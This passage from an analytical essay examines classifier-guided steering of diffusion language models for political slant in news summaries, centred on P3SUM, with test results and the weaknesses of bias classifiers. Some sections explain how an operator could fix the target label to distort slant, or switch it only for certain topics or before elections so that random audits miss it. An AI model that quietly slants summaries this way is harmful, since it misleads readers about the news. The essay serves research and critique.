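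P3SUM meets the condition because its generator and its bias classifier both derive from RoBERTa-base. In the sentiment experiment with SSD-LM, the classifier that supplied the gradients was built on RoBERTa, while the one that graded the results was built on BERT, which has a different tokenizer. That difference would have prevented the BERT classifier from steering generation, but it could still grade finished text by splitting the words into its own tokens.

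The classifier must also be differentiable, meaning the operator can compute gradients through its weights. This rules out a commercial service that returns only a label, as well as a panel of readers. Operators who have only such a scorer can still generate many drafts and keep the one that scores best, but they can't use it to steer the text while the model is writing it.

So "any" means any open-weight classifier that shares the generator's tokenizer. That is a much smaller set, but the restriction would not stop a determined operator, because articles with political labels are available to researchers and fine-tuning a small open-weight model on them is routine. The restriction is a bigger problem for someone who wants to replace a poor classifier with a better one. P3SUM's classifier, for example, was trained on American news sources, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other countries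 define left and right differently. A better classifier for German or Indian politics would not work with P3SUM if it were built on a base model with a different tokenizer.

Tejaswi and colleagues have since shown that a partial vocabulary match can be enough. They steered LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, using scorers that shared only 45 or 55 percent of its vocabulary. Tokens that the scorer lacked received no gradient. The steered answers still scored higher than the best of several unsteered drafts, although the same scorer was used for both steering and grading. For political text, much would depend on which words the scorer lacked. If "undocumented" or "illegal" were missing, the gradient could steer the text only through words that signal a political slant less clearly.

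### What "without retraining" leaves out

P3SUM's generator had to be trained to write summaries. RoBERTa-base had learned to fill gaps in existing text, so Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it for 20,000 steps on articles paired with summaries. The same weights are then used for all three labels, so changing the slant from left to right takes no further training.

When Liu and colleagues ran the bias classifier on the reference summaries in two standard news collections, 57 and 61 percent got a different label from the article they summarised. A generator fine-tuned to imitate such summaries will probably pick up some of these shifts, which the gradient then has to counteract.

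An operator therefore does most of the work once, at the start, and can add each new slant with almost no extra work. Generating text is slow, though. SSD-LM took 25 seconds to produce 25 tokens in 1,000 rounds, and P3SUM also runs its classifier forwards and backwards in every round. That speed would be tolerable for a publisher who summarises each article once for all readers, but too slow for a chatbot that writes a new answer for each user.

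### One label separates preserving, neutralising and distorting

The target label y, in the second step of the loop, determines which political slant P3SUM steers its output toward. P3SUM sets y to the article's own label. An operator could instead fix it at "centre" or "right" without changing the weights, the classifier or λ. The table shows the resulting target label for each setting.

| Choice of y | Left-leaning article | Centrist article | Right-leaning article |
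|---|---|---|---|
| The article's own label | Left | Centre | Right |
| Always "centre" | Centre | Centre | Centre |
| Always "right" | Right | Right | Right |

The top row shows stance preservation, the middle row neutralising and the bottom row distortion. Different rows can give the same result for some articles. A summariser fixed at "right" treats a right-leaning article exactly as P3SUM would, and one fixed at "centre" treats a centrist article faithfully. An inspector who tested only articles from conservative outlets would find no fault with a system that distorted everything else. An operator could also preserve slant in general and switch y to "right" only for articles about taxes, or only in the week before an election, and a test on a random sample of news might easily miss the change.

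Liu and colleagues argue that a summary should preserve the original's slant rather than neutralize it. They think a faithful summary keeps the writer's intent and point of view as well as the facts, so changing the slant misrepresents the author and may mislead the reader. This argument is most convincing for opinion pieces, because a neutral summary of a column against a tax would hide the writer's opposition to it.

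Preserving the article's political slant also has a practical advantage over aiming for neutrality, because anyone can check the summary against the article. Neutrality has no such reference point, so whoever chooses the classifier decides what counts as neutral.

There is also a good case for correcting a report's slant in the summary. An app may show the summary without the outlet's name, so readers may not know to allow for the slant. A faithful summary of the gloomy unemployment report would omit the starting rate, as the report did. Readers who want to know what happened, rather than what one writer made of it, would be better served by a summary that put the figure back. But steering towards "centre" would not reliably do that, because the gradient contains no information about the missing fact.

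P3SUM may not preserve slant exactly even when it works as designed. Its classifier has only three labels, so mildly and strongly left-leaning articles get the same target. Liu and colleagues describe the gradient as a correction for drafts that have drifted from the article's stance, but their formula adds it in every round. The gradient weakens as the probability of "left" approaches 1, but it doesn't stop pushing when the summary is as far left as the article. The summary of a mild article could therefore be more partisan than the article and still count as a success, because the labels match.

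### Guidance in newer diffusion models

P3SUM's generator is much smaller than the diffusion models that followed it. Tae and colleagues converted Mistral-7B, an autoregressive open-weight model with seven billion parameters, to use the +K and −K representation. The conversion took about 45 billion tokens of training text, but the converted model answers general questions and needs only 100 rounds. In a simple comparison without speed optimisations, it answered a batch of eight prompts in 77 seconds, while the autoregressive version took 480.

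Researchers steered TESS 2 with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer and again needed a matching tokenizer. At the best guidance strength, TESS 2's score on a test of general instruction-following rose by three points. At much higher strengths, its output was mostly dashes, which the reward model still rated highly. The steering formula is essentially the same as P3SUM's, so a bias classifier built on Mistral could replace the reward model.

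LLaDA and Dream, two open-weight models of similar size, use masks instead of noisy scores. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, predicts a token for each, fills in the few it is most confident about and repeats. It usually can't change a token once it has filled it in. In that mode, a classifier can still score a guess at the whole passage in every round, but it loses the ability to undo early word choices, which was part of what made diffusion attractive for P3SUM.

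To guide these models, the program adds a correction to the logits of the remaining blanks. To find the correction, it fills the blanks provisionally, scores the completed text and computes the gradient. It can give the scorer averaged embeddings, as P3SUM does, or draw definite tokens. The scorer was trained on definite tokens, but the gradient can't pass back through the step that draws them. *VGAS* (2026) describes the standard workaround, in which the program scores the definite tokens and then computes the gradient as if it had used the averages.

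Tejaswi and colleagues mix the two inputs according to how unsure the model is at each position:

input = (1 − w) × averaged embedding + w × embedding of the drawn token

The weight w is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, divided by the highest possible entropy. If the model assigns equal probability to "estate" and "death" and none to any other word, w is only about 0.06, so the scorer receives almost the pure average. If thousands of words are still possible, w approaches 1 and the scorer receives a real word.

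The gains look smaller when a separate language model rates the answers. On one benchmark, at the more random of two settings, the best answer's reward score rose from 5.11 for unsteered drafts to 5.70 for steered ones, while the separate model's rating rose only from 4.02 to 4.04. At the less random setting, the reward score rose from 3.05 to 4.90 and the separate model's rating from 3.93 to 4.06. Taking more than four gradient steps per round made the separate model's rating fall sharply.

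Guidance is also becoming faster. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found in *FastGuide* that computing the gradient once and reusing it for several tokens made steered writing up to 4.4 times faster, with similar quality. The program must still update the generator's own predictions after each new token, because guidance makes tokens chosen at the same time more likely to clash. Among pairs of tokens the model was about to fill in together, the average number of clashes per answer rose from 1.04 without guidance to 2.47 with it.

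A different design applies guidance to a plan for the text. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) built STAR-LDM, a model that pauses before writing and uses diffusion to refine a list of 768 numbers representing the meaning of the next passage. An autoregressive generator then writes the passage from this plan. The plan mainly affects words that carry content. In a story about a carnival, for example, it made "ring toss" and "gold fish" more likely. Guiding the plan might suit framing, which depends on which facts a text includes, but the researchers tested only sentiment and toxicity. Unlike P3SUM, STAR-LDM can't use a ready-made text classifier, so the operator has to train a small one on noisy plans.

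Some guidance works without a classifier. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, ran LLaDA with and without its instruction at each step and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. They trained a small controller to vary the strength of this exaggeration as the text took shape. For changes of sentiment, the controller learned to apply strong guidance at the start and weaker guidance later. For required keywords and for length, it applied the strongest guidance in the early and middle stages. P3SUM uses the same λ in all 1,000 rounds, so its guidance may be too weak at first and disturb the wording needlessly near the end.

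With the learned schedules, LLaDA turned positive sentences negative more than 99 percent of the time, but turned negative sentences positive only about 40 percent of the time. If the same is true of political slant, a generator could be much easier to steer in one direction than the other, and an average over both would hide the difference.

Of these guided diffusion models, only P3SUM has been tested on political text. *DLM-SWAI* (2026), which steers LLaDA and Dream by another method, covers writing level, politeness and toxicity. The closest recent work on politics and group bias uses activation steering. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, shifted the output of an autoregressive Llama model along a partisan direction, and *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) describes how to induce a chosen group bias in LLaDA. An operator repeating P3SUM with a modern generator could download Dream or LLaDA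 and prompt it for a summary without fine-tuning it for the task. The operator would first have to train a new bias classifier, because P3SUM's relies on RoBERTa's tokenizer, which neither model uses.

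## Tests of steered news text

Only two published experiments appear to have steered news text with a political classifier's gradients. One produced headlines in 2021, and the other is P3SUM.

### Headlines steered left and right

Cao and Wang (2021), in *Inference Time Style Control for Summarization*, used BART, an autoregressive summariser they had trained to write a headline from an article's opening paragraph. Their method resembles PPLM but needs less computation because it shifts only the decoder state, the last list of numbers the network computes before the logits. For each new word, the program drafts that word and two more, a classifier scores the headline so far, and the program moves the decoder state along the gradient of the score. For headlines, it does this 30 times per word.

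Cao and Wang trained one classifier to recognise left-leaning headlines and another to recognise right-leaning ones. The classifiers' F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 100, were only 76 and 78. On average, they gave BART's unsteered headlines a score of 0.19 for the wanted slant, and steering raised this to 0.31. Ranking several candidate headlines without a gradient reached 0.30, so judging by the classifiers' scores alone, the gradient was barely better than ranking.

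Tests with human judges gave different results. Cao and Wang took 80 opening paragraphs from centrist articles on AllSides, a site that groups left, centre and right coverage of the same story, and had each system write a left and a right headline for each paragraph. The judges read each pair, decided whether the two headlines differed in slant and, if so, labelled them. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

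| Who or what wrote the pair | Judges saw a difference | Correct labels among those | Seen and correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists at left and right outlets | 60.8% | 73.3% | 44.6% |
| BART with gradient | 42.5% | 53.9% | 22.9% |
| BART with a restricted vocabulary | 25.8% | 51.6% | 13.3% |
| BART with ranking | 24.5% | 52.5% | 12.9% |
| Summariser trained on labelled headlines | 11.6% | 71.4% | 8.3% |

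The judges noticed a difference far more often with the gradient method than with ranking, although the two methods had nearly the same classifier scores. But they could hardly tell which steered headline was which. The percentages fit a total of 240 judgements, three per pair. If so, the judges were correct in 55 of 102 judgements of steered headlines, where guessing would give about 51, and in 107 of 146 judgements of the journalists' headlines.

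The gradient made the headlines differ, but it did not reliably make one sound left and the other right. The task is hard, since the judges saw no difference in 39 percent of the real pairs published by opposing outlets. The method worked much better on an easier target. When Cao and Wang steered summaries towards simple language, judges ranked the steered version simplest of four 48.4 percent of the time, compared with 19.0 percent for plain BART.

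Some of the political headlines have the intended slant. Given a paragraph about the Obama administration's efforts against gun violence, the program wrote "u.s. moves to curb gun violence with new rules" when steered left and "obama admin to tighten gun control laws" when steered right. In another case, the paragraph reported that President Trump would accept a steel border barrier, but the left-steered headline announced an invented budget proposal that would increase the number of military contractors.

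Cao and Wang also counted words and found that the steered headlines used more emotional language than neutral ones, whichever slant they were meant to have. Emotional wording may be the easiest way to raise a classifier's score. That would explain why the judges noticed a change but could not tell its direction.

### How often unsteered summaries change label

Before steering any text, Liu and colleagues measured how ordinary summarisers change the slant of news articles. They drew 500 random articles from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories, and POLITICS, a collection of political news labelled by leaning. Six summarisers, including ChatGPT, condensed the articles, and a bias classifier compared the summaries with the originals. Between 55 and 62 percent of the summaries had a different label from the article. With BRIO, a summariser related to BART, the label changed from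 left to right in 33.2 percent of cases and from right to left in 4.2 percent.

A label can change because the summariser altered the slant or because the classifier misread one of the texts. The figures don't distinguish between the two, so the apparent large-scale, unintended distortion may partly reflect classifier errors. The labels matched 38 to 45 percent of the time, which is close to the one-third expected from guessing if the three labels were equally common.

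The classifier seems to have mislabelled one published example. BRIO's summary of a centrist article about the divided country Joe Biden faced included "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change", which the classifier labelled as right. Liu and colleagues explain that the summary focuses on the challenges awaiting the new administration. That may be so, but I doubt many American readers would consider the sentence conservative.

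Later studies disagree about how summarising affects political slant. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2025) examined 20,344 articles on contested American issues and found that several well-known language models leaned towards the Democrats. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports a reduction in bias. The P3SUM figures describe summarisers from 2023 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

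### What the gradient added in P3SUM

The main test measured how often a summary kept its article's label. It used POLITICS, CNN/DM and a third collection, XSUM, which pairs BBC stories with one-sentence summaries. It compared the steering method with three dedicated summarisers and three chat models, each tried with and without an instruction to respect the article's political bias.

| Share of summaries that kept the label | POLITICS | CNN/DM | XSUM |
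|---|---|---|---|
| P3SUM | 54.36% | 55.32% | 54.75% |
| Best rival | 53.52% (Vicuna, instructed) | 48.65% (BRIO) | 53.19% (Vicuna) |
| P3SUM without the gradient | 33.66% | 39.53% | 52.44% |

Liu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 13.7 percent. This is the relative difference between scores of 55.32 and 48.65 on CNN/DM, a lead of 6.67 percentage points. The lead is 1.56 points on XSUM and 0.84 on POLITICS, the only one of the three collections devoted to political news.

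Some of the models P3SUM was compared with were also weak. Given an article about the Republican congressman Paul Ryan, Vicuna, a chat model with seven billion parameters, returned a copyright notice, and the larger Falcon returned an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Liu and colleagues marked both as failures to preserve the slant, though neither is really a summary. Telling the chat models to respect the article's bias helped in only five of nine comparisons. Newer models follow instructions much better, so P3SUM's narrow lead over this group is poor evidence of how it would compare with a well-prompted model today.

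Switching the gradient off gives much better evidence that steering works. Without it, P3SUM's success rate on POLITICS fell by 20.7 points to 33.66 percent, which was lower than any rival's and about what guessing would achieve. The gradient therefore took P3SUM from last place to first. Its lead is narrow despite this large effect because the generator was bad at preserving slant without the gradient.

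The success rate treats a slip from left to centre the same as a flip from left to right. Liu and colleagues also report the average distance between the two labels, counting a slip as one step and a flip as two. On POLITICS without the gradient, 66.34 percent of summaries had the wrong label and the average distance was 0.93. If every wrong label were a slip, the average would be 0.66. Each flip adds one more step, so the extra 0.27 means that about 27 percent of all summaries were flips. With the gradient, that share fell to about 10 percent, so the gradient seems to have been good at preventing flips, at least as the classifier measures them. It did less on CNN/DM, where flips fell from about 21 to 17 percent.

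On XSUM, the gradient raised the success rate by only 2.31 points, while feeding the generator its own previous prediction, a step unrelated to politics, raised it by 8.80. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. A one-sentence summary has few words for the gradient to change, and British stories on all sorts of subjects may contain few of the cues that the classifier learned from American political news.

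The exact value of λ made little difference. In the trials the researchers used to choose 4,000, the success rate varied by about four percentage points. It peaked at about 44 percent, well below the rates in the main test, so these trials presumably used a different sample.

### The cost in quality and accuracy

P3SUM's summaries are less similar to the reference summaries than those of BRIO, the best dedicated summariser. The usual measure is ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference. For single words, P3SUM scored 41.12 on CNN/DM and 37.48 on POLITICS, while BRIO scored 46.21 and 47.91. The POLITICS comparison is less meaningful because that collection has no human-written summaries, so Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT's as references.

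The paper lists the lower ROUGE scores among the drawbacks of steering, but scores were slightly lower still with the gradient switched off, at 39.66 on CNN/DM and 36.24 on POLITICS. The gap to BRIO therefore seems to come from the small diffusion generator. At λ = 4,000, the gradient caused no loss of quality that ROUGE could detect, which slightly weakens the hope that poor quality will give a steered summary away. However, ROUGE is a crude test, and in these experiments the gradient pushed summaries towards the article's own slant.

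Accuracy was a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues had people check P3SUM's summaries of 150 POLITICS articles, 50 for each label, and only 49.33 percent were faithful to the facts. P3SUM had scored 0.93 out of 1 on CNN/DM in their automatic test of factuality. The two figures come from different collections and do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to make the automatic score less reassuring.

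The published failures include factual errors. P3SUM's summary of a left-leaning editorial about tax cuts included the claim that Barack Obama "has earned less than $250,000", apparently a mix-up with the taxpayers whose cuts he wanted to keep. Its summary about Donald Trump's planned immigration speech added that Obama had blamed someone for the government shutdown, though he had left office two years earlier. Both summaries also received the wrong political label. The editorial summary from T5, an older summariser, kept the left label because it copied the editorial's closing argument.

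Nobody checked the facts in summaries that P3SUM generated without the classifier's gradient, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from steering. The ROUGE results suggest that the generator caused most of them. If so, an operator could avoid many errors by using a better generator.

### A classifier that scores its own work

Liu and colleagues cite the same bias classifier for steering P3SUM's summaries and for scoring them, which could give P3SUM an advantage that the rival summarisers did not have. Some of its success could come from wording that scores well with that classifier but that no reader would recognise as political.

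Sentiment experiments suggest how large the advantage can be. In the comparison that Han and colleagues compiled, PPLM's success rate was 13 percentage points higher when measured with the classifier used to steer it than with an outside classifier. The gap was 25 points for M&M LM, another method that can use ready-made classifiers, and about five points for SSD-LM, the method most similar to P3SUM. A five-point gap would leave P3SUM just ahead of BRIO on CNN/DM but erase its lead on POLITICS and XSUM. A 13-point gap would put it behind on CNN/DM as well.

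Lorandi and Belz (2026) found a similar pattern across the field in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They re-tested twelve systems, including PPLM but not P3SUM, and averaged the results of three classifiers for sentiment and for topic. The new results differed substantially from the published ones and were mostly worse.

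The best evidence against this objection is the human check of 150 articles. The raters found that 59.09 percent of P3SUM's summaries preserved the article's stance, compared with 54.36 percent by the classifier's measure. The difference is within the margin of error, which is about eight points either way for a sample of that size. The rates were 63 percent for left-leaning articles, 56 percent for centrist ones and 58 percent for right-leaning ones, so there is no sign that the method works in only one direction.

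This makes it unlikely that P3SUM's success rate is mostly an artefact. It does not validate the comparison with other systems, because the raters judged only P3SUM and might have approved 59 percent or more of BRIO's summaries too. They also saw no summaries written without the gradient, so the classifier is still the only evidence for the 20.7-point effect on POLITICS. Liu and colleagues do not report how many raters took part or how often they agreed, which matters because political stance is open to dispute.

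### Deliberate distortion remains untested

Liu and colleagues warn about misuse in the P3SUM paper, but they include no experiment that deliberately pushes a summary away from its source's slant, such as setting the target to "right" for a left-leaning article and measuring the result.

Their nearest experiment used prompts rather than gradients. They showed ChatGPT an article with its reference summary as an example, then asked it to summarise the same article. When the reference summary had flipped the article's political label from left to right, ChatGPT's summary did the same 62 percent of the time. When the reference summary had kept the label, ChatGPT's summary flipped it from left to right 35 percent of the time. This comparison exaggerates the example's influence, because only left-leaning articles can flip from left to right. All the articles in the first group were left-leaning,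 but those in the second could have had any label.

Other researchers have deliberately slanted news using different methods. In *A Transformer-based Framework for Neutralizing and Reversing the Political Polarity of News Articles*, Liu, Jia and Vosoughi (2021) built a system that finds the most partisan sentences in an article and rewrites them to be neutral or to lean the other way. Their human evaluation found that it did this without making the text harder to read. They hoped to weaken echo chambers by making the same news palatable to both sides, but acknowledged that rewording might also change the underlying message. Unlike classifier guidance, their system needed a network trained specifically for rewriting. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tests summaries written from a political perspective requested in the prompt.

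Most research since P3SUM has addressed other problems. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested how well 11 models could summarise each political side separately, as a way of exposing readers to both. *CtrlDiff* (2025) steers a newer diffusion language model without retraining it, but the tests cover only sentiment. No published study appears to have used a classifier's gradients to reverse the slant of a full news summary.

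P3SUM's results allow only a rough guess at how well the technique would reverse an article's slant. When the target is the article's own label, the source text and the gradient usually push the summary in the same direction. To reverse the slant, the gradient would have to counteract the article, which the generator uses as input in every round. Even when the target was the article's own label, P3SUM got that label only 55 percent of the time on CNN/DM, while the same technique almost always got the wanted sentiment in Han and colleagues' experiment. Their generator only had to continue a short opening phrase, so it could produce any text that suited the label. A summariser has to work with the facts in the article, so reversing the article's slant is probably harder than preserving it. Reversal may be easiest when an article quotes both sides at length, because the summary can then favour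 one side's material without inventing any.

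## What a bias classifier measures, and what happens when text is optimised against it

Most of the success rates in those tests come from a bias classifier, often the same one that supplied the gradients. Their meaning depends on what the classifier learned to recognise, which depends on the labels on its training articles.

### Where the labels come from

Most developers give each article the rating that an organisation such as AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check has given its outlet. This makes it easy to label a million articles, but it also labels a left-leaning paper's football reports as left-leaning. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, ran a topic classifier on one such collection, and it labelled only a third of the articles as political. Most of the examples they checked from the rest were not about politics.

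AllSides also rates individual articles, which is slower than rating whole outlets. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) describes the process as several rounds of review by in-house experts. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 of these articles from 73 outlets, and only 3.11 percent had a different label from their outlet.

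That figure may overstate the case for copying outlet ratings onto articles, because AllSides chooses articles to show how each side covers a story and so may favour typical ones. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses a collection of 2,659 neutral, 1,148 left-leaning and 627 right-leaning articles. Copied left and right ratings would mislabel the neutral articles, which make up 60 percent of the total. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), two annotators agreed with outlet ratings on 90.0 and 81.7 percent of articles, and the study treats such ratings as conventions, not as objective truth.

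Using only three labels also imposes sharp cutoffs on a gradual scale. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* labels an outlet as left if its Media Bias/Fact Check score is below −3.5. NBC News, at −3.6, counts as left, but a score 0.2 higher would have put it in the centre with CBS News.

### The POLITICS classifier

P3SUM's classifier comes from the work of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) on *POLITICS*, a language model specialised in political news. They gathered about 3.7 million articles on American politics that 11 US outlets published between January 2000 and June 2021, and labelled them by outlet. They then trained RoBERTa further with a method that compares coverage of the same story.

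The program takes an article from a left or right outlet, called the anchor, and finds two others on the same story, one from the anchor's side and one from the opposite side. The network turns each article into a list of numbers, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = max(0, d(anchor, same side) − d(anchor, opposite side) + δ)

Here d is the distance between two lists and δ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero when the opposing article is at least δ farther from the anchor than the friendly one. All three articles cover the same event, so the topic helps little in telling them apart and the network has to use differences in selection and wording.

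The network could also rely on each outlet's habits, such as a standard line at the end of every article. The researchers therefore added a second comparison, in which the network must separate the anchor from an article by the same outlet on a different story. A network that relied on house style would place the two close together, which would increase its training loss. In a third exercise, the network predicts hidden words, especially names and emotional words.

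After fine-tuning on each of six tests of ideology, POLITICS had an average F1 of 68.59, compared with 64.34 for plain RoBERTa. On news articles from AllSides, the two were nearly level, at 74.93 and 74.75. The AllSides test used later articles than the training data, but the same outlets could appear in both, so a model could still score better by recognising the outlet. Removing the comparison designed to discourage this raised POLITICS's AllSides score by 0.70.

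Users must fine-tune POLITICS on labelled texts before it can predict a political leaning, according to the *POLITICS* model card, posted by frederickxzhang. P3SUM's classifier must therefore have had this extra training, and its faults will depend partly on the labels used.

### Recognising the outlet instead of the slant

Baly and colleagues showed that developers can badly overestimate a classifier's accuracy. They tested BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, on 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. BERT labelled 79.8 percent correctly when its training data included other articles from those outlets, but only 36.8 percent when it included none. Giving every article the most common label would have been right 41.7 percent of the time.

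Even after the names of authors and outlets had been deleted, a BERT model trained to identify which of 73 outlets published an article was right 80.1 percent of the time, so the writing itself still identified the source. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) calls this kind of failure shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a rule that works on the test data but fails when the data change.

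Training the classifier to represent articles with the same leaning similarly, even when they came from different outlets, raised accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 51.4 percent. Adding the profiles of each outlet's Twitter followers raised it to 72.0 percent, while the profiles alone gave 62.7 percent. The follower profiles therefore predicted the label better than the article's text did, even after the improved training.

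### More recent tests

Volf and Simko fine-tuned POLITICS on one collection of texts at a time. For collections with all three labels, its average F1 was 81.1 on new texts from the same collection and 46.4 on other collections, where guessing would give about 33. Training on nine of ten collections narrowed the gap, with an average F1 of 84.9 on those nine and 64.1 on the one left out. The collections differ in genre and period as well as in outlet, so these figures don't show which difference lowers F1 the most.

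Two studies from 2026 report better results on unfamiliar outlets. In *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a classifier choosing between left and right correctly labelled 75.4 percent of 99 articles from two new outlets, where guessing would give about half. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy, which gives each label equal weight, of 76.9 percent on outlets absent from training, only somewhat lower than on familiar ones. Its classifier's labels also matched those of human coders on over 70 percent of the articles the coders considered clearly partisan. The collapse that Baly and colleagues found is therefore avoidable, but about a quarter of the labels are still wrong.

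Summaries may be harder to classify than articles. The news texts in Qbias, one of Volf and Simko's collections, average 66 words, which is much closer to the length of a summary than a full article is. Even after training on Qbias and nine other collections, POLITICS scored only 51.0 on Qbias, compared with 84.6 on Baly and colleagues' full articles. Length may not be the only reason, but P3SUM's classifier has to work on texts of at most 120 tokens. It would be sensible to test the classifier on summaries first, as the study of AI browsers did by checking labels by hand on 25 articles and 75 summaries.

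Text that isn't about politics is also a problem for a political classifier, because it has no correct political label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the P3SUM paper that CNN/DM contains such articles, and P3SUM had its largest lead over its rivals on that dataset.

### Left and right outside the United States

All 12 collections that Volf and Simko found are in English and concern American politics. The ratings behind such labels may also reflect American standards. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) observes that Media Bias/Fact Check seems to follow the American Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.

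The left–right scale doesn't fit the politics of some countries. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a test set of Bangladeshi news, uses labels such as "Govt leaning" because the main divide in Bangladesh is over support for the government. For Germany, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, replaced the three labels with a continuous scale from −1 to 1. They derive the scale from texts by German parties, with newspapers as reference points, and would retrain the model after a political shift.

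Coarse political classification generalises to new sources to some extent. España-Bonet's *Multilingual Coarse Political Stance Classification of Media* (2023) trained classifiers that identified the editorial line of most unfamiliar newspapers in English, German, Spanish and Catalan. But identifying a newspaper's line from many articles is easier than labelling a single summary.

### What an operator can download

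Volf and Simko tested nine ready-made classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores on Baly and colleagues' articles and on the short texts in Qbias. Guessing would score about 33 with three labels and 50 with two.

| Classifier | Training data | Labels | Full articles | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias prediction AllSides DeBERTa | Baly and colleagues' articles | 3 | 65 | 46 |
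| Political bias BERT | Baly and colleagues' articles | 3 | 57 | 29 |
| Political DEBATE large | Party platforms, politicians' tweets | 3 | 51 | 37 |
| DistilBERT political fine-tune | Unknown | 3 | 26 | 21 |
| DistilBERT-PoliticalBias | Statements written by GPT-4 | 3 | 17 | 23 |
| DeBERTa political classification | Unknown | 2 | 61 | 55 |
| DistilBERT political tweets | Politicians' tweets | 2 | 57 | 53 |
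| Political ideologies RoBERTa | Statements written by GPT-4 | 2 | 43 | 47 |
| BERT political bias fine-tune | Unknown | 2 | 35 | 47 |

The two best three-label scores on full articles come from classifiers trained on that same collection, so they probably overstate how well those classifiers would do on other articles. A classifier that gave every article the same label would score about 17.

Documentation is often poor. Three of the nine don't disclose their training data. Another public model, *bert-political-lean-classifier-v2*, was uploaded by rafaelstankiewicz with a description only 31 characters long.

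P3SUM needs a classifier that shares RoBERTa's tokenizer, so of the nine it can use only the one built on RoBERTa. That classifier scored 99 on statements like those in its training data but between 43 and 51 on seven news collections, which is no better than guessing. Volf and Simko have since published a much better option, a version of POLITICS fine-tuned on ten collections, but they haven't tested whether it recognises outlets instead of slant.

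### Why steering makes the errors worse

A classifier that makes many errors can still be good enough for counting. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) uses a classifier with an F1 of 0.74 to measure ideological drift in AI answers about the news. It argues that random errors would tend to hide a real drift rather than create a false one, but concedes that the classifier's accuracy might differ between ideologies. The argument is fair for text that wasn't written with the classifier in mind.

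When text is steered with a bias classifier's gradients, the classifier's errors are no longer random, because the gradients favour wording that the classifier mistakes for slant as well as wording that is actually slanted.

Suppose a classifier's score depends on two cues, a partisan phrase with weight a and a habit of house style with weight b. One gradient step of strength λ increases the first cue by λa and the second by λb, so the score rises by λ(a² + b²). If the weights are equal, half the rise comes from house style, and if b is twice a, four-fifths of it does, although a reader would notice only the partisan phrase.

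The proportion might be worse in a summary, because the source article limits which facts the generator can plausibly include but leaves it more freedom over style.

Optimisation could also target names. Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined which words POLITICS weighted most heavily in a sample article and found "Ashley Judd", "worst" and "Trump" among them. Such words may help to sort real articles, but adding a politician's name to a summary does not make it conservative or liberal.

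### When the classifier is satisfied and the text is not

The clearest demonstration is Bing and Shao's August 2026 study, in which unrestrained optimisation produced the repetitive and off-topic text mentioned earlier. The study uses a design called a concept bottleneck. An encoder compresses a restaurant review into a code with 32 numbers for each of four attributes: sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Small classifiers predict the attributes from this code, and a generator learns to reproduce the review from it.

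An operator who wants a new review with chosen attributes has no existing review to compress into a code. Classifier inversion instead starts from the labels and adjusts a code in 50 gradient steps so that the small classifiers predict those attributes.

The optimiser satisfied those classifiers, but the text it produced did not have the intended attributes. Across four generators, separate classifiers found the intended attributes 41.5 to 46.9 percent of the time, compared with about 42.5 percent for guessing. A language model judged 20 of the samples and found no fluent reviews. Nine were loops or jumbles of words, and the other 11 had drifted into other subjects, such as city news.

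Bing and Shao traced the failure to how far the codes lay from the centre of the training data. On their scale, the code of a real review averaged 1.0. Codes that produced good text lay at 0.5 to 0.6, while inverted codes lay at 3.3 to 3.7, a range the generator had not been trained on. In one model, the inverted codes disturbed the generator's internal values about 40 times as strongly as the code of a real review did.

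Regularisation, a penalty for straying from the training data, undid part of the damage, raising accuracy to 57.4 percent with GPT-2 and 52.8 percent with a LLaMA model. Even the best regularised versions remained 7 to 29 points behind a simpler method that trains a small network to predict the average code for the wanted labels and uses no classifier gradient when generating text.

Outside classifiers did not always expose the problem. In a test of sentiment alone, one classifier found the intended sentiment in 50.0 percent of the inverted samples, no better than guessing, while another found it in 91.6 percent. Bing and Shao attribute the higher figure to its tendency to label garbled text as positive. That can't fully explain the result, because that classifier also recognised 83 percent of the samples meant to be negative. Some sentiment may have survived in text too garbled to pass as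 a review.

### How much of this applies to P3SUM

P3SUM cannot fail in quite the same way, because its classifier scores a draft of the summary, while Bing and Shao's small classifiers scored only a hidden code. The generator also makes a new prediction in every round, which pulls the text back towards ordinary language, much as the penalty pulled the codes back towards the training data. Bing and Shao limit their claim to generators that work from an encoder's codes.

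PPLM, which is more similar to P3SUM, scored 42.49 percent on the same restaurant reviews, according to figures Bing and Shao take from earlier work. Its fluency constraints evidently did not guarantee control, but the task required four attributes at once, which is harder than one political label.

P3SUM does share one weakness, in that its gradient rewards only the classifier's score. At moderate strength, the likely result is a fluent summary, not gibberish, that gets the right label partly for the wrong reasons. This can't account for all of P3SUM's success, since human raters agreed that most of its summaries kept the article's stance.

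### Reading a rise in the score

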